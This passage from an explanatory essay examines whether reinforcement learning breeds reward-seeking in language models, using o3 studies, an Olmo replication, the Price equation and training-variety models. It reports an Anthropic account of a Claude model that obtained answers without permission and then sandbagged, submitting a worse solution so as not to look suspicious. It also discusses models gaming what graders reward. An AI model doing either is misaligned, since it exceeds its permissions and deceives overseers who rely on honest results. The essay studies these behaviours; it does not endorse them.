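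The evidence is limited. Most of the tests involved code, and the trend was weaker and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers also deliberately chose versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model receives. But there are signs of the same tendency elsewhere, including a small case of the concealment Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, one of its Claude Mythos models obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

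In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on 4 December 2026, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One student project on one model does not overturn the result for o3, and the two models differ in much more than their stage of training. The finding does suggest that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seekers, but when it does remains an open question.

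### Which traits spread in training?

Researchers have begun to answer this with mathematics borrowed from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $z$ be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let $w$ be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's share of all answers, up to a common scale. Leaving out every cause of change except selection, the equation is

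$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the share of answers with the trait, $\bar w$ is the average of $w$, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher $w$. Suppose a model considers what the grader wants in 20% of its answers, and those answers have an average $w$ of 0.8 while the rest average 0.6. The covariance is then 0.032 and the average of $w$ is 0.64, so the share rises by 0.05, from 20% to 25%. The share can rise even if nobody rewards the trait itself, as long as the trait tends to occur in answers that do well for other reasons.

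The researchers first checked this in a toy system where the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits that correlated positively with that quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that never occurred could not spread, however useful it would have been. This is one way learning from text may have made reward-seeking possible, because a language model may already produce a few thoughts about graders for training to reinforce, while a network that starts from random moves produces none.

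Variety in training may also matter. If developers spread 10,000 rounds of training over 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If they spread them over 1,000 tasks, it gets 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds either way, so more variety favors it over the tricks. DeepMind trained a new Atari network for each game, so this kind of competition couldn't arise, but AI companies now train one model on many tasks.

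*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of this process, reports that even when reward-seeking thoughts start out very rare, enough variety can still make them dominant. The boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so the variety $D$ needed for a starting probability $p$ is roughly

$$D \propto p^{-k}$$

for some constant $k$. If $k$ were 0.5, a thought 100 times rarer would need only 10 times as much variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which appeared on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

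If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, the old picture of a reward-maximising agent may describe later systems better than it described DQN or the first language models. But reward is only one thing a successful model might pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training could favour equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Developers can also change what they reward. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction. On over 80% of more than 50 tests of good behaviour, these models did better than an ordinary baseline that used the same amount of computation. The results are encouraging, but a model that had merely learned what graders like might also do well on such tests.
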